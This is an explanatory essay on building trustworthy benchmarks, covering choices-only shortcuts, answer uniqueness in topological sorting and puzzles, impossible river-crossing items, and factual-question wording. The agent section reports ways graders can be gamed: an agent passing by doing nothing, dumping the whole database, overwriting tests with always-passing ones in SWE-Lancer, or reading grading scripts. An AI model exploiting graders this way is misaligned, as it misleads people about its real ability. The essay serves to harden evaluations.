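A model can choose the right option without seeing the question, either by noticing something trivial about the options or by working out what the question probably was. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues give the example of four options: a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink. It might also reason that the other three are hard to dispose of, guess that the question is about recycling, and choose the can on that basis.

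Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, argue that the second kind of success is less of a problem because it uses knowledge and reasoning. They tested 12 models on three benchmarks. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a school science benchmark, without seeing the questions. The researchers then read 180 pieces of written reasoning from three other models. Some relied on trivial features, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but this was more common in failures than in successes. When a model guessed the missing question, its guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time if it chose the correct answer and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one.

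This is good evidence that models can reconstruct questions, but weaker evidence of how often they do, because written reasoning may not show what determined the answer. The researchers found that another model could predict the chosen option from the reasoning more than 90% of the time, and that the reasoning mentioned clues they had planted. The reasoning is therefore informative, but it may still be incomplete.

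*Deep Ignorance* provides evidence that doesn't depend on what models write. O'Brien and colleagues trained one model on ordinary text and others on text with documents about dangerous biology filtered out. With the stricter filter, accuracy fell from 73.3% to 49.1% on the 405 questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but only from 43.2% to 34.7% on the rest. Picking the longest option requires no knowledge of biology, so a model that relied on length alone should have lost little accuracy. The larger fall on the 405 questions suggests that knowledge of the subject contributed to many of those answers, although these models did see the questions.

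*BenchMarker* tries to separate the two kinds of success. It flags an item only if models choose correctly without the question and also fail to guess what the question was. On TruthfulQA, this reduced the share of suspect items from 83% to 6%. Removing flagged items from 12 benchmarks left the ranking of ten models unchanged. However, the models' scores ranged from 53% to 88%, so this is weak evidence about whether such items could change the ranking of models with very similar scores. The judge that compares the guessed and original questions agreed with human reviewers on 82% of items.

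Whether it matters that a model can infer the question depends on what the test is for. If the aim is to find out whether a model knows some biology, recognizing the only true statement among four is partial evidence that it does. But if the aim is to test reading or reasoning from the details of a question, a model that answers without the question has avoided the task. On Ovcharov's filtered items, GPT-5.6 scored higher without the question than five models did with it. A score of 50% could therefore mean quite different things for different models.

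A high choices-only score shows that an item can be solved from the options alone, but it doesn't directly show how a model uses the full item. Contrast sets can help with that. Like the mirrored items for arguments, they keep the options and change the question so that a different option is right. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* describes earlier work that used contrast sets on commonsense questions and found no model that ranked high because of clues in the options.

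### An agent that passes by doing nothing

An agent is a model that acts over several steps, for instance by searching a database or changing a booking. Agent tests rarely have lettered options, but their graders can still give credit to a response that ignores the task.

In tau-bench, an agent handles customer requests for an airline or a shop. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes, and the agent should refuse them. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had scored 35% on the airline tasks.

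This was possible because the key defined success on the impossible tasks as leaving the database unchanged. An agent that looked up the ticket, read the rules and refused the request left the database in the same state as an agent that did nothing. A few other tasks accepted any response that contained a certain piece of text, so an agent could pass them by printing the entire database. Together, the two tricks were enough to pass about 40% of the airline tasks.

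Dropping the impossible tasks would create the opposite fault, since an agent that never refused would lose no points. Refusal is worth testing because even the best of nine models in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) wrongly carried on with 23.5% of tasks made impossible by removing a tool that each one seemed to need. A better solution is to pair each impossible request with a nearly identical possible one, such as changing a ticket that does allow changes. The agent would get credit only for handling both correctly, so an agent that did nothing would score zero.

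The experiment also exposed weak tests. Graders counted 223 of the supposedly impossible tasks as completed by GPT-5.5, including 38 from tau-bench, and 460 as completed by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, including 106 from tau-bench. Either the missing tool was unnecessary or the grader accepted a result the agent reached without doing the intended work.

Zhu and colleagues drew up a checklist to catch such faults, with three parts:

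- **Task validity** asks whether an agent can succeed only if it has the skill in question. Designers should check the keyed results, keep them where the agent cannot reach them, reset the environment between tasks, and write a program that solves each task to prove that a solution exists.
- **Outcome validity** asks whether the grader accepts exactly the successful results. The checks depend on the kind of result. For text, the grader should accept equivalent wordings and reject a list of every possible answer. For changes to a database, the required result should be complex enough that a trivial action doesn't produce it.
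- **Reporting** covers publishing the data and grading code, estimating the effect of known flaws, and giving statistical uncertainty and baseline scores.

Of ten well-known benchmarks assessed with the checklist, seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. In SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, an agent could score 100% by overwriting the tests with tests that always passed. CVE-Bench, a security benchmark, counted one kind of attack as successful whenever the word "SLEEP" appeared in a database log, whether or not the command had run. Correcting that check removed an overestimate of 32.5 percentage points.

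A newer benchmark, *HealthAgentBench* (2026), checks for these faults before release. Its developers run several strong agents on each new task and review what the agents did. If an agent finds a shortcut, such as a grading script it can read, they redesign the task.

### Tests to run before release

The simplest baselines need no language model, so a designer can repeat them after every change to the items. Small differences from chance are normal, since random guessing on 1,000 four-option questions scores within about 2.7 percentage points of 25% in 95% of attempts. A larger gap in either direction suggests that the correct answers follow a pattern.

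For the choices-only test, the designer should use the strongest models available from several companies, exclude any that helped write or filter the items, and test every rotation of the choices. A score above chance is a reason to read the items for clues, and a reason to stop if those clues could change what the benchmark appears to show. The limits in the table are judgments, and a high-stakes test may need tighter ones.

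| Baseline | Result that should stop a release |
|---|---|
| Always choose the same position | Any position scores above chance by more than luck explains |
| Choose the longest, the shortest or the odd one out, or "all of the above" where offered | Any rule scores above or below chance by more than luck explains |
| Show strong models only the options | A model beats another that sees the question, or often succeeds without being able to guess the question |
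| Run an agent that does nothing | It passes any task that should require looking something up or taking action |
| Run an agent that prints everything it can access | It passes any task that asks for a specific answer |
| Remove a tool that the task should require | An agent still passes, and its record shows no legitimate alternative |

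## Making a topological sorting question have one right answer

A multiple-choice question limits a model to the listed options. When a model has to write the answer itself, there may be several right answers but only one in the key. Topological sorting is a clear example because a program can count the right answers. The model receives a directed graph without cycles and has to give a topological order, which lists the nodes so that every edge goes from an earlier node to a later one. In scheduling, an edge from A to B means that task A must finish before task B starts.

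### How many orders a graph allows

Take six nodes in two separate chains, A→B→C and D→E→F. A valid order has to keep each chain in sequence, but the two can interleave in any way. Choosing which three of the six places go to the first chain settles the whole order, so the number of valid orders is

6! / (3! × 3!) = 20.

If the answer key stores only one of these orders and the grader uses exact match, a model that solves every such graph but picks among the valid orders at random will score 5%.

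Other graphs with six nodes have anything from one valid order to 720:

| Six-node graph | Valid orders | Average exact-match score for a perfect solver that picks at random |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of six | 1 | 100% |
| Two chains of three | 20 | 5% |
| Three chains of two | 90 | 1.1% |
| One node with edges to the other five | 120 | 0.8% |
| No edges | 720 | 0.1% |

For graphs that don't break up into simple chains, a program can count the orders recursively. For each node with no incoming edges, it counts the orders of the graph without that node, then adds up these counts. Saving the count for each set of remaining nodes avoids repeated work, but a graph with n nodes can have up to 2ⁿ such sets, so the method suits small graphs.

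Real models don't pick at random, and neither do the programs that write answer keys. On the two chains, three standard methods give different correct orders. A program that always takes the alphabetically first available node returns A, B, C, D, E, F. One that takes all the available nodes in rounds returns A, D, B, E, C, F. One that follows each chain to its end and fills in the order from the back returns D, E, F, A, B, C. A model that usually orders nodes the same way as the answer-key program could score 100% on such graphs, while an equally skilled model that usually orders them another way could score zero.

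### When only one order is valid

A topological order is the only valid one exactly when the graph has an edge from each node in the order to the next.

Suppose first that a valid order v₁, v₂, …, vₙ has an edge from each node to the next. Any valid order must then put v₁ before v₂, v₂ before v₃, and so on, so the original order is the only one.

Now suppose that two consecutive nodes, vᵢ and vᵢ₊₁, have no edge between them. Swapping them gives a different order. Every other pair of nodes stays in the same relative order, so every edge still points forward and the new order is also valid.

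One run of Kahn's algorithm, which Arthur Kahn published in 1962, is enough to test the condition:

1. Count the edges that enter each node. A node with a count of zero is ready.
2. Write down a ready node, then delete it and the edges that leave it.
3. Lower the count of each node that those edges entered. Any node whose count reaches zero becomes ready.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no node is ready. If some nodes are left over, the graph has a cycle.

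The graph has exactly one valid order if and only if there is never more than one ready node. Each step is forced when only one node is ready, but when two are ready, either can come next and both choices lead to a complete order. Checking this takes time proportional to the number of nodes plus the number of edges, so a designer can test every graph in a benchmark. A quick cross-check is to look for an edge between each consecutive pair of nodes in the finished order, since the order is unique exactly when all of those edges exist.

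### Why random graphs rarely qualify

The obvious way to get such graphs is to generate random ones and keep those that pass. Suppose the generator fixes a hidden order of n nodes and adds each possible forward edge with probability p. The hidden order is always valid, so a second one is impossible only if all n − 1 consecutive edges are present. The chance of that is

pⁿ⁻¹.

If each possible edge is included with probability p = 0.5, the chance that a random directed acyclic graph has exactly one topological order is 1 in 512 with 10 nodes, 1 in 524,288 with 20, and about 1 in 17 billion with 35, the largest size in NLGraph.

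Some generators draw a new p for each graph, uniformly between 0 and 1. The chance that a graph has a single valid order then averages 1/n, so about one in ten graphs with 10 nodes would be kept. Nearly all the graphs kept are dense. For 10 nodes, their average p is 10/11, and they average about 42 of the 45 possible edges, compared with 22.5 before the selection. A benchmark built this way would test sorting almost entirely on graphs in which nearly every pair of nodes has an edge.

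### Building the graph around its answer

It is much easier to choose the answer first and build a graph that allows no other:

1. Put the nodes in a random order.
2. Add an edge from each node to the next.
3. Add some extra edges, each from an earlier node to a later one.
4. Give the nodes new labels at random.
5. Shuffle the list of edges.

Step 2 guarantees that only one order is valid. The extra edges all agree with that order, so they can't create a cycle or make another order possible. The relabeling in step 4 is redundant in principle because step 1 already picks a random order. But many generators create nodes in numerical order and add the edges afterwards, and a separate relabeling step keeps the answer from following that numerical order.

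Here is an example with six nodes. Say the random order is 4, 1, 6, 3, 2, 5. The consecutive edges are 4→1, 1→6, 6→3, 3→2 and 2→5, and the program adds three more, 4→6, 1→2 and 6→5. It then renames 4, 1, 6, 3, 2 and 5 as C, F, A, E, B and D. After shuffling, the model sees these edges:

A→D, E→B, C→A, B→D, F→A, A→E, F→B, C→F

Kahn's algorithm confirms that there is no choice at any step:

| Step | Ready | Edges deleted |
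|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C→F, C→A |
| 2 | F | F→A, F→B |
| 3 | A | A→E, A→D |
| 4 | E | E→B |
| 5 | B | B→D |
| 6 | D | None |

The only valid order is C, F, A, E, B, D. Removing the edge between any two consecutive nodes would allow other orders. Without E→B, for example, A and B are both ready after step 2, and the graph has five valid orders.

The extra edges make the question harder because a model that follows one skips a node. For example, a model that starts at C and follows C→A skips F. Without extra edges, the graph is a single chain, and the model only has to find the edge that leaves each node.

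### Clues in the labels, the edge list and the edge counts

Relabeling the nodes is easy to forget. Skianis, Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis (2024), in *Graph Reasoning with Large Language Models via Pseudo-code Prompting*, made their sorting questions by numbering the nodes of random graphs from 1 to n and pointing every edge from the lower number to the higher. This is a simple way to avoid cycles, but it also makes 1, 2, 3, …, n a valid order for every graph in the set, so a model can produce a valid order without reading the edges.

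With a plain prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 88% on small graphs of 5 to 11 nodes, 59% on medium ones and 28% on large ones of up to 51 nodes. The researchers had expected a plain prompt to fail on all their harder tasks and noted that it excelled on this one. Asking the model to think step by step lowered its score on small graphs to 62%, and giving it pseudo-code for the task lowered it to 72%. These drops would make sense if the model often just counted upward when given the plain prompt but attempted the sort when given the longer ones.

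How much of the 88% counting upward can explain depends on whether the grader accepted every valid order. The paper says the grader searched the model's output for the result and compared it with predefined answers, which doesn't settle the question. If every valid order counted, a model that always counted upward would have scored close to 100% at every size. GPT-3.5 did not, so it must sometimes have done something else. If only a stored order counted, 88% is surprisingly high. The generator drew p uniformly, so only about one small graph in seven would have had a single valid order, and the model must often have picked the stored order from among several. Counting upward could explain that too if the stored orders were mostly ascending. Skianis and colleagues have released their evaluation code, and running a program that always answers "1, 2, 3, …, n" through it would show what the shortcut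 scores.

Also, a shortcut only helps a model that uses it. Mixtral, an open model that received the same questions, scored 39%, 6% and 4% with the plain prompt.

If a graph with n nodes has only one valid order and its nodes are relabeled at random, listing the labels in ascending order gives the right answer with probability 1/n!, or 1 in 720 for six nodes.

The order of the edge list can give the answer away in the same way unless the edges are shuffled. Graph software commonly lists edges by starting node, in the order the nodes were created. For the six-node example, such a list would read C→F, C→A, F→A, F→B, A→E, A→D, E→B, B→D. The starting nodes appear in the order C, F, A, E, B, which leaves D for last.

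One drawback of shuffling is that models can be sensitive to how a graph is written. *Lost in Serialization* (2025) compared models' answers to the same graph problems after renaming the nodes, reordering the edges and changing the text format. Fine-tuning on graph problems made models less sensitive to new names but more sensitive to ordering and format, while larger models without this training were more robust. One shuffle per graph is enough to remove the clue, but testing several shuffled versions of each graph would also measure how much a model's score depends on the layout.

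Neither step hides the number of edges at each node. In a graph built by this method, early nodes tend to have many outgoing edges and late nodes many incoming ones. If each extra edge appears with probability p, the number of outgoing edges minus the number of incoming ones falls by an average of 2p from each position to the next, except at the two ends. In the six-node example, the differences are 2 for C, 1 for F, 0 for both A and E, −1 for B and −2 for D. Sorting the nodes by this difference, without following any path, gives the correct order except for the tie between A and E.

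Exact match limits the damage because a nearly correct order scores zero. The clue is strongest when p is high, and on a graph with every possible edge it gives the full answer. Keeping p low makes the average differences small compared with the random variation between nodes. A program that sorts nodes by edge counts is also worth running on the finished test, and its score is worth publishing, as with the other question-blind and shortcut baselines.

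### Unique graphs, a tie-breaking rule or a checker

A designer who prefers ordinary graphs can either state a rule that selects a single order or accept every valid order.

| Design | Graphs it allows | What the model must do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs with one valid order | Only those with a path through every node | Find the order | The graphs are unusual and never contain a tie |
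| A stated tie-breaking rule | Any without a cycle | Find an order and follow the rule at every tie | The score mixes two skills |
| A checker | Any without a cycle | Find any valid order | Some graphs are much easier to guess than others |

A common tie-breaking rule is to take the ready node with the smallest label at every step. This makes the answer unique for every graph without cycles, and a program can find it by adding one line to Kahn's algorithm. However, the question has to describe the procedure. In a graph with nodes 1, 2 and 3 and a single edge, 3→1, the rule gives 2, 3, 1, because node 1 isn't ready at the start. The wording "smaller numbers first where possible" could also mean 3, 1, 2, which puts node 1 as early as it can go. The program also has to compare labels as numbers, because comparing them as text puts 10 before 2.

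The nodes still need relabeling under this rule. If every edge runs from a lower number to a higher one, taking the smallest ready node always gives 1, 2, 3, …, n.

A model that sorts correctly but breaks one tie incorrectly gets no credit under this design. That is fair if the aim is to test whether it can follow a precise procedure. To test sorting, it is better to grade each response once for validity and once for following the rule, and to report both scores. This separates a model with 90% valid orders and 40% rule-following ones, whose errors are mostly in breaking ties, from a model with 40% on both, whose errors are in sorting.

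CLRS, a 2022 DeepMind benchmark named after a standard algorithms textbook, trains neural networks to imitate 30 algorithms, including a depth-first topological sort. For each graph, it stores the one output that its version of the algorithm produces when it visits nodes in index order. On the chains A→B→C and D→E→F, that output is D, E, F, A, B, C, while the smallest-label rule gives A, B, C, D, E, F. A single stored output suits CLRS because the benchmark is meant to test imitation of a particular algorithm, including its intermediate steps, but it would not suit a question that asks a language model for any valid order.

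Wang and colleagues point out that a graph can have several valid sorts, so NLGraph asks the model for any one of them and an external program checks the response. The standard version of the benchmark has 530 sorting questions, with 5 to 10 nodes at the easy level, 11 to 25 at the medium level and 26 to 35 at the hard level. Wang and colleagues found that prompts with step-by-step reasoning generally did worse on this task than prompts with plain worked examples. Because any valid order counted, the result can't be due to one kind of prompt leading the model to break ties differently from an answer key, which would have been a serious alternative explanation under exact match.

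A checker that accepts any valid order makes some graphs easier to guess than others. If a graph with n nodes has K valid orders, a random order passes with probability K/n!. For six nodes, that is 0.1% for a single chain, 2.8% for two chains of three and 16.7% for one node with edges to the other five. Exact match has the opposite bias, since a perfect solver that picks a valid order at random matches the key with probability 1/K. Sparse graphs usually have many valid orders, so they look easier under a checker and harder under exact match. Publishing K for each small graph, or an estimate for larger ones, would let readers separate this effect from real differences in difficulty. Checkers can also contain errors.

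### Published scores with an unclear grader

The choice of grader matters most when a paper doesn't state it for each task. In *G1*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced Erdős, a dataset with 50 kinds of graph question, and trained models on it by rewarding correct answers. Standard graph software supplies the stored answers. For tasks with several solutions, such as shortest paths and Hamiltonian paths, *G1* says that programs verify each response. It doesn't say whether topological sorting is one of these tasks.

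The sample question has six nodes and the edges 1→6, 1→5, 1→4, 1→3 and 1→2. Any order that starts with 1 is valid, so there are 120 right answers, but the only stored answer is 1, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, which follows the order of the edge list. Under exact match, a model that copied that order would be marked right, while one that answered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 would be marked wrong even though its answer is also valid.

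The scores hint at how the grader works. On topological sorting, o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 48%, below the 60% of the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 25% to 74% after training only on questions paired with stored answers. GPT-4o-mini also beat o3-mini on tasks that ask for the order in which a search visits the nodes, which also depends on how the search breaks ties. On breadth-first search, GPT-4o-mini scored 52% and o3-mini 17%. Yet o3-mini made no mistakes when counting nodes or detecting cycles.

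We would expect this pattern if the grader compared responses with a single stored order. Training on the stored answers would teach a model which valid order the software tends to produce, while a stronger model that tends to produce other valid orders would lose points. But the evidence isn't conclusive. The OpenAI models seem to have answered only about 25 sorting questions each, and o3-mini also trailed GPT-4o-mini on shortest paths, where Guo and colleagues do describe using a program to verify answers. Something else, such as the format of its answers, could have lowered o3-mini's scores on all of these tasks.

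The results on GraphWiz's sorting task are even harder to reconcile. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *GraphWiz*, asked models for "one of the topology sorting paths", which implies that any valid order should count. The test has 400 graphs with an average of about 24 nodes. Three papers have reported scores on it:

| Paper | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *GraphWiz* | GPT-4, no worked examples | 5.0% |
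| *GraphWiz* | GPT-4, two worked examples | 25.3% |
| *GraphWiz* | GraphWiz models after the first stage of training | 18% to 28% |
| *GraphWiz* | GraphWiz models after the second stage | 47% to 85% |
| *G1* | GraphWiz 7B after the second stage | 15.0% |
| *G1* | G1-7B, the best of nine models | 24.3% |
| *Rethinking and Benchmarking* | GraphWiz 13B after the first stage | 30.3% |
| *Rethinking and Benchmarking* | GPT-4o-mini | 100.0% |

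*Rethinking and Benchmarking Large Language Models for Graph Reasoning* reports that GPT-4o-mini sorted all 400 GraphWiz graphs correctly by reasoning in words, without writing a program. In the same paper, the model scored 20.0% on NLGraph's sorting questions and 59.0% on those of another benchmark. GraphWiz's sorting graphs have up to 50 nodes, while NLGraph's graphs have at most 35. A model that fails four fifths of the NLGraph questions is unlikely to have answered every GraphWiz question correctly through skill alone.

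One possible explanation is that GraphWiz's edges, like those of Skianis and colleagues, all run from lower numbers to higher ones, and that the 2025 evaluation accepted any valid order. GPT-4o-mini could then have scored 100% by listing the nodes in numerical order. The GraphWiz paper's worked examples for maximum flow, another directed task, fit this explanation, since all 37 of their edges go from a lower number to a higher one. If the generator for the sorting task works the same way, and the earlier evaluations required a particular stored order, that would also explain why GPT-4 and the models in *G1* scored so low.

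This remains a guess. The examples come from a different task, and none of the three papers describes how it graded topological sorting. An evaluation that was too lenient in some other way would also produce a perfect score. The 2025 paper says that graph benchmarks lack a common evaluation method, and its list of errors in GraphWiz's data covers Hamiltonian paths and subgraph matching but not sorting. Two checks would narrow down the explanation: counting how many of the 400 graphs have an edge from a higher number to a lower one, and submitting the ascending order for every graph to each of the three graders.

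Until then, the 70-point gap between GPT-4o-mini and GraphWiz is not good evidence that one sorts better than the other. A model trained to write out a long sorting procedure can make a mistake at any step, whereas a model that counts upward has almost no chance to make one.

### What unique graphs leave out

A graph with only one valid order is unusual because a single path must pass through all its nodes, which fixes the order of every pair. If the nodes were tasks in a project, no two could run at the same time. Real dependency graphs, such as those for university courses or software packages, nearly always have some nodes that don't depend on each other.

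A test made only of graphs with one valid order can't measure whether a model recognizes ties. A model that treats every graph as having one valid order, or gives a false reason why one of two independent tasks must come first, could still get full marks. A model trained on many of these graphs could also learn to look for a path through all the nodes, which fails on graphs without one.

Questions whose answer is a single value avoid this restriction, because they have one right answer on any graph without cycles. The simplest is whether node u must come before node v. The answer is yes exactly when a path leads from u to v, so this is a reachability question, which a program can answer quickly.

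The answers then need balancing like those of any other yes/no question. The chains A→B→C and D→E→F give 30 ordered pairs (u, v), and the answer is yes for only 6 of them, so always answering no would score 80%. On a six-node graph with a single valid order, the answer is yes for exactly half of the 30 pairs. Many of those yes items are too easy because the edge from u to v appears in the list, as it does for 8 of the 15 in the six-node example. A designer who wants to test longer paths should leave out those pairs and the matching no items, in which the listed edge runs from v to u. If only the yes items were removed, a direct edge would signal the answer no.

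To test ties directly, the question can offer three answers: u must come first, v must come first, or either can. On the two chains, 6 of the 15 pairs have a fixed order and 9 do not. If the questions are chosen so that each answer is correct equally often, a model that always gives the same answer scores only a third.

Numeric questions are harder to guess. The earliest position a node can take is one more than the number of nodes with a path to it, and the latest is n minus the number of nodes it has a path to. On the two chains, B can come as early as second and as late as fifth. A model can't find these limits by producing one valid order, because that order may put B anywhere from second to fifth. "How many valid orders does this graph have?" is harder still, and for the two chains the answer is 20.

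Three-way questions don't require the model to write out a complete order, which may be the skill the designer wants to test. A test can also include full sorting questions, some on graphs with only one valid order and some on ordinary graphs, where a checker accepts any valid order. If a model does well on the graphs with one valid order but poorly on the three-way questions, it can follow a forced sequence but doesn't recognize when it has a choice.

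## Checking that puzzles, mathematics and factual questions have exactly one answer

Most questions need two tests, one to show that an answer exists and one to show that there is no second answer. For a topological ordering of a graph, one run of Kahn's algorithm does both. No model can correctly answer a question that has no answer, and if a question has two, a model can lose the point for a correct response. When the grading program accepts every valid answer, the designer needs only the existence test.

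### Solving a logic puzzle twice

In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, each speaker either always tells the truth or always lies, and the task is to work out who does which. Suppose A says that B is a liar, B says that A is a liar, and C says that A and B are both liars. A designer can test this puzzle with a solver, a program that searches for values that meet a list of conditions:

1. Ask the solver for a solution. If there is none, reject the puzzle.
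2. Add a condition that forbids the solution it found.
3. Ask again. If the solver finds another solution, the puzzle has more than one. If it finds nothing, the solution is unique.

Here the first search might return A as truthful and B and C as liars. The new condition requires at least one of the three to differ from that answer. The second search then finds that B can be truthful while A and C lie, so the puzzle has more than one solution and fails the check.

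Adding one more clue leaves the puzzle with a single solution. Exactly one of A and B is truthful, so C's statement is false in both solutions. If A also says that C tells the truth, A must be lying, which leaves only the solution where B is truthful. When that solution is forbidden, the solver finds no other, and the puzzle passes. If B also said that C tells the truth, B would have to be a liar too. But A and B cannot both be liars, because each would then be telling the truth about the other. The puzzle would have no solution and fail at step 1.

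The same procedure works for *ZebraLogic* (2025), a benchmark of 1,000 grid puzzles in which clues determine, for example, who lives in which house and what each person drinks. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) describes the goal of such puzzles as finding a unique assignment. A grid with N houses and M attributes can be filled in (N!)^M ways, which is 4 for the smallest puzzles and about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ for the largest. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026) uses the term "uniqueness constraint" for the rule that each value belongs to exactly one house. That rule alone doesn't make the solution unique. All 4 ways of filling in the smallest grid obey it, so the clues have to rule out three of them.

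A generator can guarantee that a solution exists by choosing one first and writing only clues that are true of it. It can then delete clues one at a time, as long as a search still finds no second solution.

The solver tests a formal version of the clues, but the model reads them in English, so a puzzle can pass the test and still have two answers as worded. Suppose Eric, Peter and Arnold live in a row of three houses, Eric lives to the left of Peter, and Arnold isn't in the first house. If "to the left of" means immediately to the left, the order must be Eric, Peter, Arnold. If it means anywhere to the left, Eric, Arnold, Peter also works.

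### The impossible river crossings in Apple's test

A well-known case of missing solutions is in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple. It tested reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, on puzzles of increasing size, and reported that accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. In one puzzle, several actors and their agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The boat held two people for two or three pairs, and three people for larger numbers of pairs. A simulator checked each move, so a puzzle could have several solutions, but it needed at least one.

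Six pairs of actors and agents cannot cross the river in a boat that holds three people. Whenever there are agents on both banks, each bank must have as many actors as agents, because every actor needs their own agent and the totals are equal. The first trip that separates the agents takes at most three of them, so at least three stay behind. Unless the boat then brings every agent back, it must return with one agent and one actor to keep their numbers equal on each bank, which leaves at least four agents on the starting bank. Another agent and actor can cross, but two people must then come back. To finish, all the remaining agents would have to cross together, and the boat can't hold four. With five pairs, only three agents would have to cross together, and they fit in the boat.

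This limit was already known. *LLM+AL* (2025) lists variants of the missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle that John McCarthy discussed in 1998, including one in which five pairs can cross in a boat that holds three but six cannot. *River Crossing Problems* (2018) proves this result. The missionaries' rules are looser than the agents', so a crossing that is impossible under their rules is also impossible for the agents.

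Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that Apple's test included river crossings with no solution. With N pairs and a boat for k people, a solution exists only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. The puzzles Apple used were impossible from six pairs upward, so any model would have scored zero on them, even one that correctly said there was no solution.

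In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues limited the analysis to fewer than six pairs. They argued that their main finding still held because most of the models failed with just three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, made about four valid moves before its first error, although it was nearly perfect on a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 31 moves.

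This reply is sound for the models they tested, but not all reasoning models fail at three pairs. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times on each of several solvable cases, and it had little trouble with three pairs in a boat for two. It did worst with four and five pairs in a boat for three, so models struggled with those cases in both studies.

Gemini also solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but this is weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because adding pairs with a boat that size makes the solution longer but not much harder to find. One pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, so the solution repeats the same two steps for 197 crossings.

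A designer could have caught the error with a short program. With six pairs, there are 12 people and a boat, each on one of two banks, which gives 2¹³, or 8,192, positions. The program can follow every legal move from the starting position and check whether any sequence reaches the final one. Leaving unsolvable items in a test can only lower scores. If they make up a share u of the test, a perfect model scores 1 − u.

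### Mathematical answers that are hard to guess

Solvers cannot check most mathematics problems, so designers of mathematics sets rely on filters. Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025), in *Big-Math*, collected more than 250,000 problems for training models by rewarding correct answers. Each problem had to have a single answer that a program could verify, be hard to solve by guessing, and have a closed-form answer, meaning a number or formula and not a proof. The main filters matched these numbers of problems, some of them more than once:

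| Type of problem | Number matched | Reason for removal |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 117,018 | Easy to guess |
| Several parts | 87,984 | Needs several answers |
| Proof | 40,509 | Many correct versions, hard to check automatically |
| Yes/no | 5,375 | Easy to guess |
| True/false | 949 | Easy to guess |

The form of the answer has a large effect on the chance of a lucky guess. If one guess is right with probability g, at least one of k independent guesses is right with probability 1 − (1 − g)ᵏ. The table assumes that every possible answer is equally likely:

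| Answer | Chance per guess | Lucky answers expected in 1,000 items | Chance of at least one in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 in 2 | 500 | Nearly 100% |
| One of four options | 1 in 4 | 250 | Nearly 100% |
| Integer from 0 to 999 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 6.2% |
| 12-digit number | 1 in 900 billion | Almost none | 1 in 14 billion |

Some answers are easier to guess because they are more common. A long number can also be easy to guess if it has an obvious form, such as 2¹⁰⁰, or continues a pattern from small cases. FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that the research group Epoch AI introduced in 2024, addresses this by using problems whose answers a person has less than a 1% chance of guessing without doing the mathematics.

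Repeated attempts also matter when models check the answer key. For most of their sources, Albalak and colleagues had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, attempt each problem 64 times and a much larger one attempt it five to eight times. They kept the problem if any attempt matched the stored answer. They acknowledge that this can let through wrong answers that are common mistakes and remove hard problems that neither model solves. If the small model makes a particular mistake 10% of the time, a stored answer with that mistake has a 99.9% chance of matching at least one of the 64 attempts. A match also doesn't show that the answer is unique, because a problem with two right answers passes as soon as a model gives the stored one.

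A sample problem in *Big-Math* allows a second answer. It asks for the angles at which the parabola y = x² − x meets the x-axis, and the stored answer is 3π/4 and π/4, the angles of the tangents measured from the positive x-axis. If a model instead follows the common convention of giving the smaller angle between the curve and the axis, its answer is π/4 at both points. The problem needed to specify which angle to give.

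Albalak and colleagues also recovered 47,010 multiple-choice problems by having a language model rewrite them without the options. Another step checked that each new question made sense on its own and stated the form of the answer. For example, a problem about the price of a coat asks for dollars rounded to two decimal places. Such instructions reduce the number of acceptable responses, but the grader still has to treat equivalent forms, such as 1/2 and 0.5, as the same answer.

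### Wording a factual question so that only one answer fits

Designers of factual questions depend on careful wording and on people who check it. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short questions. The question writers had to specify what kind of answer they wanted. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" could be answered with Chicago or with the name of a law firm, so the writers had to ask "which city" or "which company". They also had to ask "what year" or "what date" instead of "when". In a question about a television character's partner, they had to name the season, since the answer could change. Questions that ChatGPT flagged for problems such as missing units went back to the writers.

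A second person then answered each question without seeing the first answer. Wei and colleagues kept a question only if the two answers matched, the second person agreed that there was a single answer, and the sources came from at least two websites.

As a final check, a third person answered 1,000 of the remaining questions. The automatic grader marked 56 of those answers wrong. On review, 15 were right, 7 were incomplete and 6 contradicted the person's own source. The other 28 revealed faults in the questions, so Wei and colleagues estimated the benchmark's error rate at about 3%. One question asked for the distance between two cities without saying whether by road or by air. Another asked when an exhibition had shown John Lennon's Rolls-Royce, which it did in both 2014 and 2015.

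The true rate could be higher, because people who consult the same source can all repeat its mistake. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions.

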